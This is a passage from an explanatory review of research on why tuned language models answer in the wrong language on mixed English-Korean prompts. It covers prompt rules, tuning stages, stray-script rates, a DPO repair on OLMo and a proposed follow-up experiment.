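Describing the correct rule in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), including how to find the language that supplies the grammar, helped some models and harmed others. On English sentences with Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate rose from 21.7% to 96.5%. GPT-5.1's rose from 24.4% to 41.5%, but fell to 16.7% when the prompt also contained four worked examples. Qwen 2.5's fell from 75.2% to 26.0%, and to 2.7% with the examples. So a model may follow the instruction "respond in English" but fail to apply a rule that calls for English.

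### What tuning did to these models

The researchers also compared the Qwen and OLMo models with their base versions. Supervised and preference tuning made the models more likely to answer in Korean, which raised the pass rate when Korean was expected and lowered it when English was expected. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers partly reversed this. The bias away from English therefore comes at least partly from tuning, which is consistent with both the overwriting and the wrong-rule explanations.

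Stray characters followed a different pattern. For Korean sentences with English nouns, the researchers counted the answers that contained letters from an unrelated script, such as Russian or Japanese.

| Stage | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.24% | 0.24% |
| Supervised tuning | 1.88% | not tested |
| Supervised and preference tuning | 7.77% | 2.00% |
| With reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 10.25% | 9.42% |

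In OLMo, reinforcement learning moved the choice of language back towards English while stray characters became more common. As with Command R's preference tuning, this is hard to explain if one control governs both. Training that changes how a model chooses a language can apparently leave its control over individual words unchanged or weaken it.

### A repair with 1,079 preference pairs

Finally, the researchers tried to teach OLMo 3.1 a better rule with DPO. They built 1,079 pairs from prompts that mix English and Korean in one sentence. In each pair, the preferred answer was in the language that supplied the prompt's grammar, and the rejected answer was not. Training made one pass over the data, or about 17 parameter updates under the stated settings.

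| Prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence, Korean nouns | 57.36 | 66.28 |
| Korean sentence, English nouns | 99.29 | 99.65 |
| English instruction, Korean text | 47.90 | 43.77 |
| Korean instruction, English text | 77.84 | 83.96 |
| English sentence, Chinese nouns | 32.47 | 49.07 |
| Chinese sentence, English nouns | 97.42 | 95.94 |

These figures come from the paper's results table. The gains stated in its text are smaller, from 54.27 to 62.11 in the first row and from 32.47 to 47.97 with Chinese nouns. The 54.27 also appears in the paper's comparison across languages, so the researchers may have mixed up two runs.

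The gain with Chinese nouns is the most interesting result. The training data contained no Chinese, so the model must have learned something more general than "answer in English when the other language is Korean". It may have partly learned the intended rule, or only become more willing to answer in English. The drop with Chinese sentences is weak evidence for the second explanation, because it is small and there was no such drop with Korean sentences. The repair made results slightly worse when the instruction was in English and the text was in Korean.

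*OLA* concludes that the failures come from too little alignment training rather than from a basic limit of the models. That is plausible, but after the repair OLMo still failed on a third of the English sentences with Korean nouns and about half of those with Chinese nouns.

### Which reading fits which model

The explanation that tuning teaches the model a wrong rule for choosing its output language fits mixed-language prompts best. Errors on these prompts mostly go in one direction, surface cues predict them, and they almost disappear when the user names a language. The explanation fits monolingual prompts less well, because Llama 2 still answered in the user's language after tuning on 15,000 English examples with a low learning rate, though nothing in the data contradicted "answer in English". Overwriting explains more there, and it can happen even when the model has no language to choose,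 as in mmT5. How well pretraining established control over output language probably determines how easily tuning damages it, which would explain why PaLM 2 withstood tuning in a single language and why Llama 2 did much worse in Korean than in Russian.

Two of the readings, that the control is weakly trained and that it is trained towards the wrong language, are hard to tell apart in practice. If a push towards English outweighs a weak signal for the user's language, both descriptions fit, and 200 Spanish conversations would be enough to correct the control either way. The success of the Language Confusion Gate is also consistent with both readings.

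Researchers could tune a base model and its English-tuned version on 25, 50, 100 and more multilingual examples, and record when each begins to answer reliably in the user's language. If both need about the same number, the English tuning probably left the control as weak as it was in the base model, and the examples supply practice that both models lacked. If the English-tuned version needs several times as many, it first has to unlearn something from the English tuning. The same experiment could include examples that teach a deliberately wrong rule, such as answering French questions in German. A model with weak control should learn this rule about as quickly as the right one, while a model with a firm habit of answering in the user's language should learn it more slowly.
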